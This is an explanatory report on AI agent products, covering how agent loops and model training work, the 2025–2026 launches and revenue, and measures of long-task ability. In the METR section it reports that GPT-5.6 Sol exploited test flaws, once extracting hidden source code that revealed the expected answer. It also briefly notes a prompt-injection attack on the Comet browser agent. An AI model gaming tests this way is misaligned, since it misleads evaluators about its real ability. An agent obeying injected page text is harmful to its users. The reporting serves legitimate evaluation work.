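# AI agent products since 2025 and whether they change how AI capability is scaled

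## What is an AI agent, and how is the model inside it made?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it has completed a task. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question with text, an agent may take hundreds of actions to repair a program or research a purchase. AI companies began selling agents in 2025. Over the same period, they shifted training effort away from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and towards reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. These two developments started an argument about whether better agents still need better pretrained models.

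### One run of an agent

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, documents a complete run of its coding agent, Claude Code. A user tells it to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The model's first output is a request to run the project's tests. The software around the model runs them and returns the results, which show three failures. The model then requests and receives the contents of the faulty file and its test file. On the third pass it requests an edit to the faulty file and another run of the tests, and this time all three pass. Its fourth output is a sentence reporting the fix. Because that output contains no tool request, the loop ends. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same pattern as three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

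The loop stops when the model's output contains no tool request, whether or not the bug is fixed. In this example, the evidence that the bug was gone came from the second test run, which the model had requested. Users can also cap the number of passes or the money spent. A cap of two passes would have ended this run before the edit.

The software around the model is called the harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The model takes in text and puts out text, and cannot open a file or run a command by itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the output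 includes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. Every request therefore contains the full history of the run, which is the model's only memory of it.

That text has a maximum length, the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or fragments of words). Large files and long logs fill it quickly. When a run nears the limit, the harness replaces the older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the run may be lost.

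An agent's success rate therefore measures a particular model and harness together. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), an open project on training data for agents, reports each model's higher score from two harnesses, which keeps a good model from looking bad because a harness is unfamiliar to it.

### How developers train the model

The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are used to turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters in stages that differ in their data and in the signal used to guide the adjustment.

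Pretraining starts with a model whose parameters are random. Developers collect trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, remove duplicates and junk, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The text itself contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label the data. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions or do tasks. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate models for every stage of their work, which few developers do. Their larger model has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens.

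In mid-training, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from different text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps agents. Pretraining typically uses stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, while a software repository or a long agent run can fill tens or hundreds of thousands. Pretraining data also contain almost no records of agents at work. The team, at NVIDIA, trained on stretches of 256,000 tokens. About 41% of the mix was pull requests (proposed changes to a program, with the discussion around them), 20% was whole repositories and 10% was records of agent runs. Another 20% was ordinary pretraining text, to preserve what the model already knew. For the agent records, the team trained the model to predict only the tokens the agent had written, because training on the tool results as well led to worse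 scores later.

Most of the benefit of mid-training came from the agent records, which were a small share of the training mix. The team mid-trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, applied a fixed course of fine-tuning, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The model solved 63.5% of them, compared with 59.7% for the same model without mid-training. When the team left the agent records out of the mix, the model solved 60.5%, a gain over no mid-training that was no larger than the variation between runs.

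There is no fixed line between pretraining and mid-training. In *No Second Run* (2026), SII and Xinxu AI put 134 billion tokens of agent data into the long-context stage of what they call pretraining, while Ettinger and colleagues call a model "base" after 100 billion tokens of mid-training. So a skill credited to an agent's "base model" may come from a stage after pretraining.

All training after this point is called post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, tuning on human preferences, and RL with rewards that a program can verify.

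Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on worked examples of good answers. For an agent, each example is the record of a whole run. *OpenThoughts-Agent* fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from its data pipeline. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) trained a small agent model, starting SFT mostly with science and mathematics and raising the share of agent data from 5.7% of the training tokens in the first stage to 68.9% in the last. It kept the agents' mistakes in the text but did not train the model to predict them, so that the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

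Preference tuning uses comparisons. People, or another model, mark which of two answers is better, and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind.

RL trains the model on tasks instead of worked examples. Each task is set in an environment, a simulated workplace with tools and a way of scoring results. The model makes a complete attempt, called a rollout, and is trained on the resulting score, called the reward. For the bug above, the reward could be whether the tests pass. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts RL for agents with earlier RL on language models, where an episode consisted of one prompt and one response. An agent acts many times, and each action can change what it sees next. Some environments add partial rewards for progress, but the main reward arrives only on completion, so a single score may have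 to guide the adjustment of hundreds of actions.

Ettinger and colleagues took about 47 days to produce the finished base model and about 9 days to post-train it, using as many as 1,024 GPUs.

### Loss, compute and success rates

Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. Each token's score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token when predicting it, and the loss is the average score over all tokens. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven for the right token. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, where lower is also better. It is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or about 7 in this example.

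A lower loss does not guarantee a better agent. Singhal and colleagues measured bits per byte, which is closely related to loss, on unseen code and agent records. Bits per byte improved with mid-training, but it did not track results after fine-tuning closely enough for the team to base decisions on it.

Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), give a simple estimate:

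C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total number of FLOPs, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. For the larger Olmo 3 model, 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion is about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Running a finished model takes only about 2N operations per token.

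*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the estimate with a detailed count for six model sizes and found differences of at most 10%. The estimate is less reliable for agents because it omits some computation that grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats this computation as small when the model's width (the number of values representing each token) exceeds a twelfth of the context length. With a context of 256,000 tokens, the width would have to exceed 21,000. The largest model in the Chinchilla fits, described next, had a width of 5,120.

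Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their losses. It is a scaling law, meaning a fitted formula that predicts performance from compute, model size or data, and it carries the name of Chinchilla, the model that the team built to test its conclusions:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the pretraining loss; N and D are again parameters and training tokens.
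- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, since nobody can fully predict text. The fit puts it at 1.69.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss that comes from a model of limited size. A is a constant, 406.4, and the exponent a, 0.34, sets how fast this part shrinks as the model grows.
- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss that comes from limited training data, with B at 410.7 and b at 0.28.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Gopher, an earlier model with about the same compute budget, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens. Its size term is smaller, at 0.052, but its data term is 0.251, so the total is higher, at 1.99. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. Because the exponents are small, returns diminish fast. Halving the size term takes nearly eight times as many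 parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as many tokens.

For a fixed training budget, the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that this ratio stayed near 20 under three possible readings of the original parameter counts, which differed by up to 15%. The formula is less reliable for forecasting, because its errors grew in the tests in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) as the gap in compute widened between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted. Developers also depart from the ratio on purpose. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter (van Duijn and colleagues), since a small model trained for longer costs less to run.

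For tasks with a right and a wrong outcome, researchers report pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by making n attempts at a task, counting the c that succeed, and computing

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. With 20 successes in 200 attempts, pass@1 is 0.10 and pass@10 is about 0.66. The team tested an early model that shares its name with today's Codex agent. It solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

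A high pass@k is useful only if someone can identify the successful attempt. When Chen and colleagues used unit tests to choose from 100 attempts at each problem, a further-tuned version of the model solved 77.5% of the problems. When they instead chose the attempt the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Comparing pass@1 with pass@k also distinguishes two effects RL might have. It might make a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally, which raises pass@1, or it might enable the model to solve new tasks, which raises pass@k even at large k.

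### The direction of scaling

Pretraining, RL and inference (running the finished model) compete for computing power, and using more for any of them can improve an agent. More pretraining compute allows a larger N or D, and more RL compute allows more rollouts. More inference compute lets an agent reason for longer, take more steps or make several attempts. Lambert reproduces an early demonstration from September 2024, in which the score of OpenAI's o1 model on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with both the compute used in training and the compute used to answer.

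The direction of scaling means whether the next unit of spending goes to pretraining, RL or inference compute. This can differ from where most compute already goes, because a lab could devote most of its compute to RL and still gain more by putting the next chip-hour into pretraining.

There are three hypotheses to test about how pretraining and RL contribute to capability. The first is that pretraining still limits what a model can do, and RL mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. The second is that RL has replaced pretraining as the main source of gains. The third is that the two depend on each other, so the same amount of RL produces larger gains on a better base model.

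## How fast did agent products grow in 2025?

Coding agents grew much faster in 2025 than agents for general computer use. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May, and by November it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could do tasks such as building a financial model or buying ingredients for a dinner party. It peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch and fell below one million within a few months.

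### The launches of 2025

Startups had already tried to sell agents in 2023, with little success. KrASIA, a technology news site, attributes this to the models available at the time. Agent startups backed by an investor it quotes were struggling by 2024, when most of them went back to robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed series of steps. KrASIA credits the revival in 2025 to better Claude models and to Manus, an agent from a Chinese-founded startup.

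OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, on January 23, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that uses its own browser to look at web pages, type, click and scroll. This meant Operator could order groceries rather than just explain how, as a chatbot would. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the underlying model combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning developed through reinforcement learning. It worked from the buttons, menus and text fields on the screen, so it did not need a special connection to each website.

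At first only US subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use Operator. Willison's *Introducing Operator* (2025) noted that it closely resembled a computer-use demonstration Anthropic had released the previous October. The reception was mixed. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out that all of Operator's demonstrations involved tasks people could already do easily without AI, such as buying concert tickets.

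Deep research followed on February 2. It searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds, whereas a chatbot with a search tool typically summarizes a few pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it takes tens of minutes to do work that would take a person many hours. OpenAI offered deep research to Pro subscribers first and extended it to all subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan on February 25.

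Manus launched in March. Asplund's *Manus at $90M/year* calls it the first consumer agent to combine browser control, deep research and connections to other services in one product. It could fill in forms, run and debug code, and make slides. Asplund reports that the $199 monthly plan came with 19,900 credits and that a task used 200 to 900 of them, or roughly $2 to $9 per task. TechNode (2025) reported that Manus relied on US companies' models. Early demand was so high that some people paid more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for an early-access code.

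Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February. DQINDIA's *Anthropic buys Bun as Claude Code hits USD 1B run rate* dates Claude Code's general release to May, the same month OpenAI released Codex as a cloud-based agent. A programmer using a chatbot had to paste in the faulty code, copy out the suggested correction and test it, but the coding agents did all of this themselves.

On July 17, OpenAI added ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT, combining Operator with deep research and the ability to run code. The agent uses a browser and a command line on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) found that it asks for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as paying.

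Two companies also released browsers with built-in agents: Perplexity's Comet in July and OpenAI's Atlas in October. Once the user gives Comet a task, it works on its own, and Staufer and colleagues found no easy way to intervene before it finishes. An agent that reads web pages may also treat text on a page as an instruction. Security researchers showed in 2025 that attackers could use a malicious page to give Comet commands, an attack known as prompt injection.

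### What the AI Agent Index found

The Index surveys agents on the market on December 31, 2025. Staufer and colleagues used language models to search for candidates, found 95, and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls without help, be able to change things on a computer, and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The team relied on public documents and developers' corrections and did not test the agents.

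Thirteen of the products were platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which businesses set up agents for their own workflows. Another 12 were chat applications with agent tools, and the team put Manus, ChatGPT agent and Claude Code in this group. The other five, including Comet and Atlas, worked mainly by operating a browser, a phone or a computer.

Of the 30 products, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025, with a surge from late 2024. The selection exaggerates this trend somewhat, because a list of products on sale at the end of 2025 leaves out earlier agents that had failed. Research also grew, with more than twice as many papers mentioning AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

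The Index is a poor guide to the size of the market because it covers only general-purpose agents, which excludes coding-only products such as GitHub Copilot. Its 30 agents do not include Cursor, a coding tool with some of the highest sales of the period.

Nearly all the agents in the Index ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Only those three companies and the Chinese developers used their own models, and nine of the business products let customers choose between model suppliers. The number of agent products therefore grew much faster than the number of models good enough to run them. When one of the three companies improves its model, many products can improve at once, including those from companies that don't train models.

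This dependence also left such firms exposed to competition from model developers. One developer who paid for Manus told KrASIA that he would rather use Claude 4 directly because the quality was better. An investor predicted that OpenAI or Anthropic would eventually own the market for general-purpose agents, reasoning that a company with the best model can easily build an agent.

### Revenue and users

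Most published sales figures for agents are run-rates, which scale a company's recent revenue, usually for one month, up to a full year. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) does the same for subscriptions alone. Either figure can be far higher than the money a young product has received. If Claude Code's monthly revenue had risen in a straight line from zero in May to the $1 billion annual rate in November, the product would have earned about $250 million over those six months.

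Anthropic announced the $1 billion figure itself when it bought Bun, a maker of software tools for programmers. The figure for February 2026 is second-hand. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put Claude Code's run-rate above $2.5 billion that month. Manus published its own results in December 2025 and later announced on its website that it had become part of Meta.

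| Product | Date | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | May 2025 | $500 million ARR, up from $100 million at the end of 2024 | Outside figure (Asplund) |
| Genspark | May 2025 | $36 million annualized revenue | Outside figure (Asplund); the same number appeared on a flyer promoting the product (KrASIA) |
| Cognition | June 2025 | $73 million ARR | Outside figure (Asplund) |
| Manus | August 2025 | $90 million run-rate | Company statement, by a co-founder (TechNode) |
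| Claude Code | November 2025 | $1 billion run-rate | Company statement (Anthropic) |
| Manus | December 2025 | Over $125 million run-rate, including $100 million ARR | Company statement (Manus) |
| Claude Code | February 2026 | Above $2.5 billion run-rate | Analyst, second-hand (Morningstar) |

Claude Code was still a small part of Anthropic's business in late 2025. Willison reports in *Anthropic acquires Bun* that the company's published run-rate rose from $1 billion in January to $5 billion by August and $7 billion by October. Claude Code accounted for roughly a seventh of that total, or about $1 billion. This figure excludes revenue from selling model access to other companies, some of which make coding agents.

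Genspark, a general-purpose agent founded by a former Baidu vice president, reported the most striking early growth. Flyers at a San Francisco summit in June 2025 advertised $36 million in annual recurring revenue after 45 days. It reportedly reached its first $10 million in nine days, compared with 21 months for Cursor. KrASIA cautions that the accounting may be imprecise. Annualizing a few weeks of sales would also overstate revenue if people who subscribed out of curiosity cancel.

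Traffic to both sites soon fell. Estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company, show monthly visits to Manus dropping by 27%, from 23.8 million in March to 17.3 million in June. Visits to Genspark fell by 13% between April and June. KrASIA also reports that Manus had 23 million monthly active users in its first month, but that number is suspiciously close to the number of visits. One person can visit many times, so the true number of users was probably much lower.

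Manus's revenue nevertheless kept growing, which suggests that it was earning more from a smaller audience. Its run-rate rose by about 39% between August and December, or just under 9% a month on average. The company reported monthly growth of more than 20% since the release of Manus 1.5, so most of the increase must have come after that release. By December its agents had processed 147 trillion tokens and created 80 million virtual computers, an average of about 1.8 million tokens per virtual computer. A typical chatbot exchange uses far fewer.

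### The forecasts for 2025 and their outcome

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". About a year later, The Information, a technology news outlet, concluded that he had been too optimistic. Its main evidence was the weak uptake of ChatGPT agent, according to a person familiar with the project.

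OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. At its peak, four million paying subscribers used it in a week, which was 11% of the 35 million people who paid for ChatGPT but only 0.6% of the 680 million who used ChatGPT. Within a few months, the agent had fewer than one million weekly users. OpenAI also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion. According to the same person, people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that could use a browser.

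Many businesses were interested in agents in 2025, but most had not moved past trials. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 people that summer, 62% said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey's report, *The State of AI* (2025), splits that figure into 23% whose organizations were expanding their use of agents in at least one part of the business and 39% whose organizations had only begun to experiment. These figures may overstate adoption, because McKinsey earns money by advising companies on AI, and Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

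Altman's forecast was about companies' output, which user counts and adoption surveys don't measure. He came closest to being right in software. DQINDIA lists Netflix, Spotify, KPMG, L'Oréal and Salesforce among the companies that had adopted Claude Code by the end of the year.

### Why coding took off first

Programmers can test an agent's work, as in the bug-fixing run described earlier, without reading through everything it did. Few other office tasks have such tests. Someone who asks an agent to analyze a company's shares has to check the result by hand, which takes up much of the time saved. KrASIA reports that Manus users complained of invented facts and inconsistent results even on fairly simple tasks of this kind.

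Mistakes in code are also easy to undo, because software teams keep every earlier version of their files. An email is harder to take back, and a purchase may be hard to reverse. Several browser agents therefore ask before logging in or paying, which makes them safer but leaves the user with more to do. Longer tasks make the problem worse because they give the agent more chances to make an error.

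Programmers were also ready buyers. They already paid for software tools, often with an employer's money, and usually had a list of bugs to fix and features to build. By contrast, The Information described users of ChatGPT agent who had a capable tool but no clear idea what to ask it to do. Office workers outside programming were still spending modestly in late 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that non-coding users of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organizations, spent an average of less than $75 a month.

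Finally, code, commands and error messages are already text, which is what a language model takes in and produces, and pretraining data includes a great deal of code. Operator's model, by contrast, had to interpret pictures of a screen and work out where to click on websites designed for people. Some website owners also do not want agents on their sites at all. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent when visiting Amazon's site.

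Nobody has run an experiment that separates these causes, and the products differed in other ways. Operator's high price and restriction to the United States would have limited its audience regardless of its quality. But ChatGPT agent was open to ordinary paying subscribers and still lost most of its users. Some people did pay for Manus, a general-purpose agent, though its revenue run-rate in December 2025 was about an eighth of what Claude Code had reached a month earlier.

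The same tests can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so the tasks behind the best-selling agent products of 2025 were also among the easiest to train on.

### From 2025 to late 2026

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), which attributes the rise mainly to business customers and Claude Code. Run-rate revenue reached about $81 billion by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic calculated the $81 billion figure from internal data that no outside party had verified.

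The company's reported revenue also rose, reaching $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Revenue for the third quarter alone was $17 billion, but quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). The slowdown was milder in dollars, since these figures imply that quarterly revenue rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Anthropic went public in November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

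These totals cover everything Anthropic sells, including chatbot subscriptions, so they set only an upper limit on its revenue from agents. The way customers pay suggests that agents matter a great deal. Usage-based charges made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reports that its agent products use more computing power than its others. An existing customer who hands more work to agents therefore pays more. About 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million in the year to September 30.

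Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure also rose, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter it took a $5 billion charge because it needed more hardware than expected and had to buy it at a premium on short notice. Growing use of agents therefore affects how much computing power is left for pretraining and RL.

Jason Li of the research group Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on the most capable models (summarized by Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). An agent can work all 168 hours of a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee, so Li equates this capacity with the working hours of roughly 140 to 720 million people. With cheaper models, the same chips could run almost 2 billion agents.

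Li's numbers describe capacity, not the number of agents in use. Li also counts an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's, regardless of how much each gets done. Stewart says it is an open question whether there will be enough demand for so many agents, and expects the answer to depend largely on their abilities and price. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year.

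## What does agent work demand of a model?

An agent has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p and a single error ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes 37% of 100-step tasks, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. Setting pⁿ equal to one half gives the length of task the agent completes half the time:

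n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If every step has the same independent chance of success, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this calculation to argue that slowing progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks. The feasible task gets shorter when the agent has to be more reliable. At 99% per step, an agent that must succeed 80% of the time can manage only 22 steps.

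The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair. Real agents do repair errors. If an agent noticed and fixed nine out of ten, 99% accuracy per step would be equivalent to 99.9%, apart from the extra steps spent on repairs. But one error can also make later errors more likely.

### Carrying out a plan over many steps

Sinha and colleagues designed a test that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary pairing five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The team tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first.

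All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, and the benefit of size did not shrink over the range tested. The study included at most four sizes from any one model family, too few to fit a scaling law.

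To find out why accuracy fell, the team rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The team's explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its text, and a series of mistakes is likely to be followed by another.

Model size helped with only part of this problem. When all their earlier answers were correct, a long history barely hurt models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were still almost perfect at turn 100. But they did worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. Working without the reasoning from earlier turns may also have helped, since deleting old turns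 helped ordinary models too.

Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. The measure was the largest number of words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even a model with a trillion parameters could not handle more than six. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four, while R1, the version of V3 trained to reason, managed more than 100. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. On this task, size and training to reason both helped, and neither substituted for the other.

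An agent with a command line could write a short program to add 2,000 numbers, so it would not add them this way. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, since real agents must also choose among many possible actions. But they found that earlier mistakes also led to more mistakes on three more realistic agent tests, including one on web shopping.

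### METR's time horizon

Counting steps is a poor way to compare agents, because one agent may need ten steps for a task that takes another fifty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

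METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

- P is the agent's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t.
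- h is the time horizon. When t equals h, P is one half.
- k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The first five figures below are those that Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives for METR's results.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
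| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026 update) | About a work week |

The last figure comes from a newer set of tasks that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used for METR's latest update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the original paper. At the new rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year instead of just over threefold.

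A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, six attempts would all succeed on only one task in 64. Many failures therefore come from something in the task that the agent cannot handle on any attempt, and trying again will not fix those.

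The longest horizons are the least certain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the previous set took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on that set unreliable. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

Cheating can change the result even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with the same harness. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

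The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make individual horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. However, multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not represent the same amount of progress at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

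Ordinary work is harder for agents than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR's human testers also start with little background, like new employees, so an experienced team member might need much less time. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who calculated from internal company data that agents could complete real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

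### Long context and exact tool calls

An agent may need a detail from hundreds of steps earlier, such as an instruction not to change a certain file. A large context window helps little if the model cannot find that detail. One OpenAI test puts eight similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to a particular one. In conversations of 512,000 to one million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

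A summary of an agent's history can leave out why an earlier repair failed, and the agent may then try the same repair again. OpenAI's Codex now has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills and search the earlier text. The harness provides part of the gain, but the model still has to write useful notes and search when it needs to.

Tool calls need to be precise. A person can understand a sentence with a wrong word in it, but a command with the wrong file name may fail or change the wrong file. If the command fails, it usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again. A valid command with the wrong content is more dangerous because it runs without an error.

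### Reading screens

Agents that use ordinary software must also find the right place to click. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this with detailed screenshots of professional programs. GPT-6 Astra found 92.7% of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. If ten such clicks all had to be right the first time, Astra would succeed in 47% of attempts and Sol in 7%.

The gap between Astra and Sol is much smaller on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whole tasks on a virtual desktop. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for Sol. Many clicks are easier than those in ScreenSpot-Pro, and an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it. But correcting such mistakes takes time, which may be one reason Astra's advantage was larger in speed than in score. OpenAI obtained these times by simulating the delays, and used only the part of the test that works without internet access.

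These percentages are partial scores, not the share of tasks completed. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average and that an agent earns credit for each one it passes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% on a modified version of the test but passed every checkpoint in only 41.7% of tasks, according to Steel.dev. Someone who needs a form filled in and submitted may get little value from an agent that does three quarters of the job.

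The same two figures show that real failures depart widely from the simple formula. If an agent passed each checkpoint independently 77.9% of the time, it would pass all 27 in about one task in a thousand. Fable 5.1 passed all 27 in more than four tasks out of ten, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

### Noticing failure

An agent can fix a mistake only if it notices the error. In programming, a failed test often reveals the problem. In other work, the model may have to judge its own output, and telling it to do so doesn't always help enough. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check their running totals, earlier mistakes still led to new ones.

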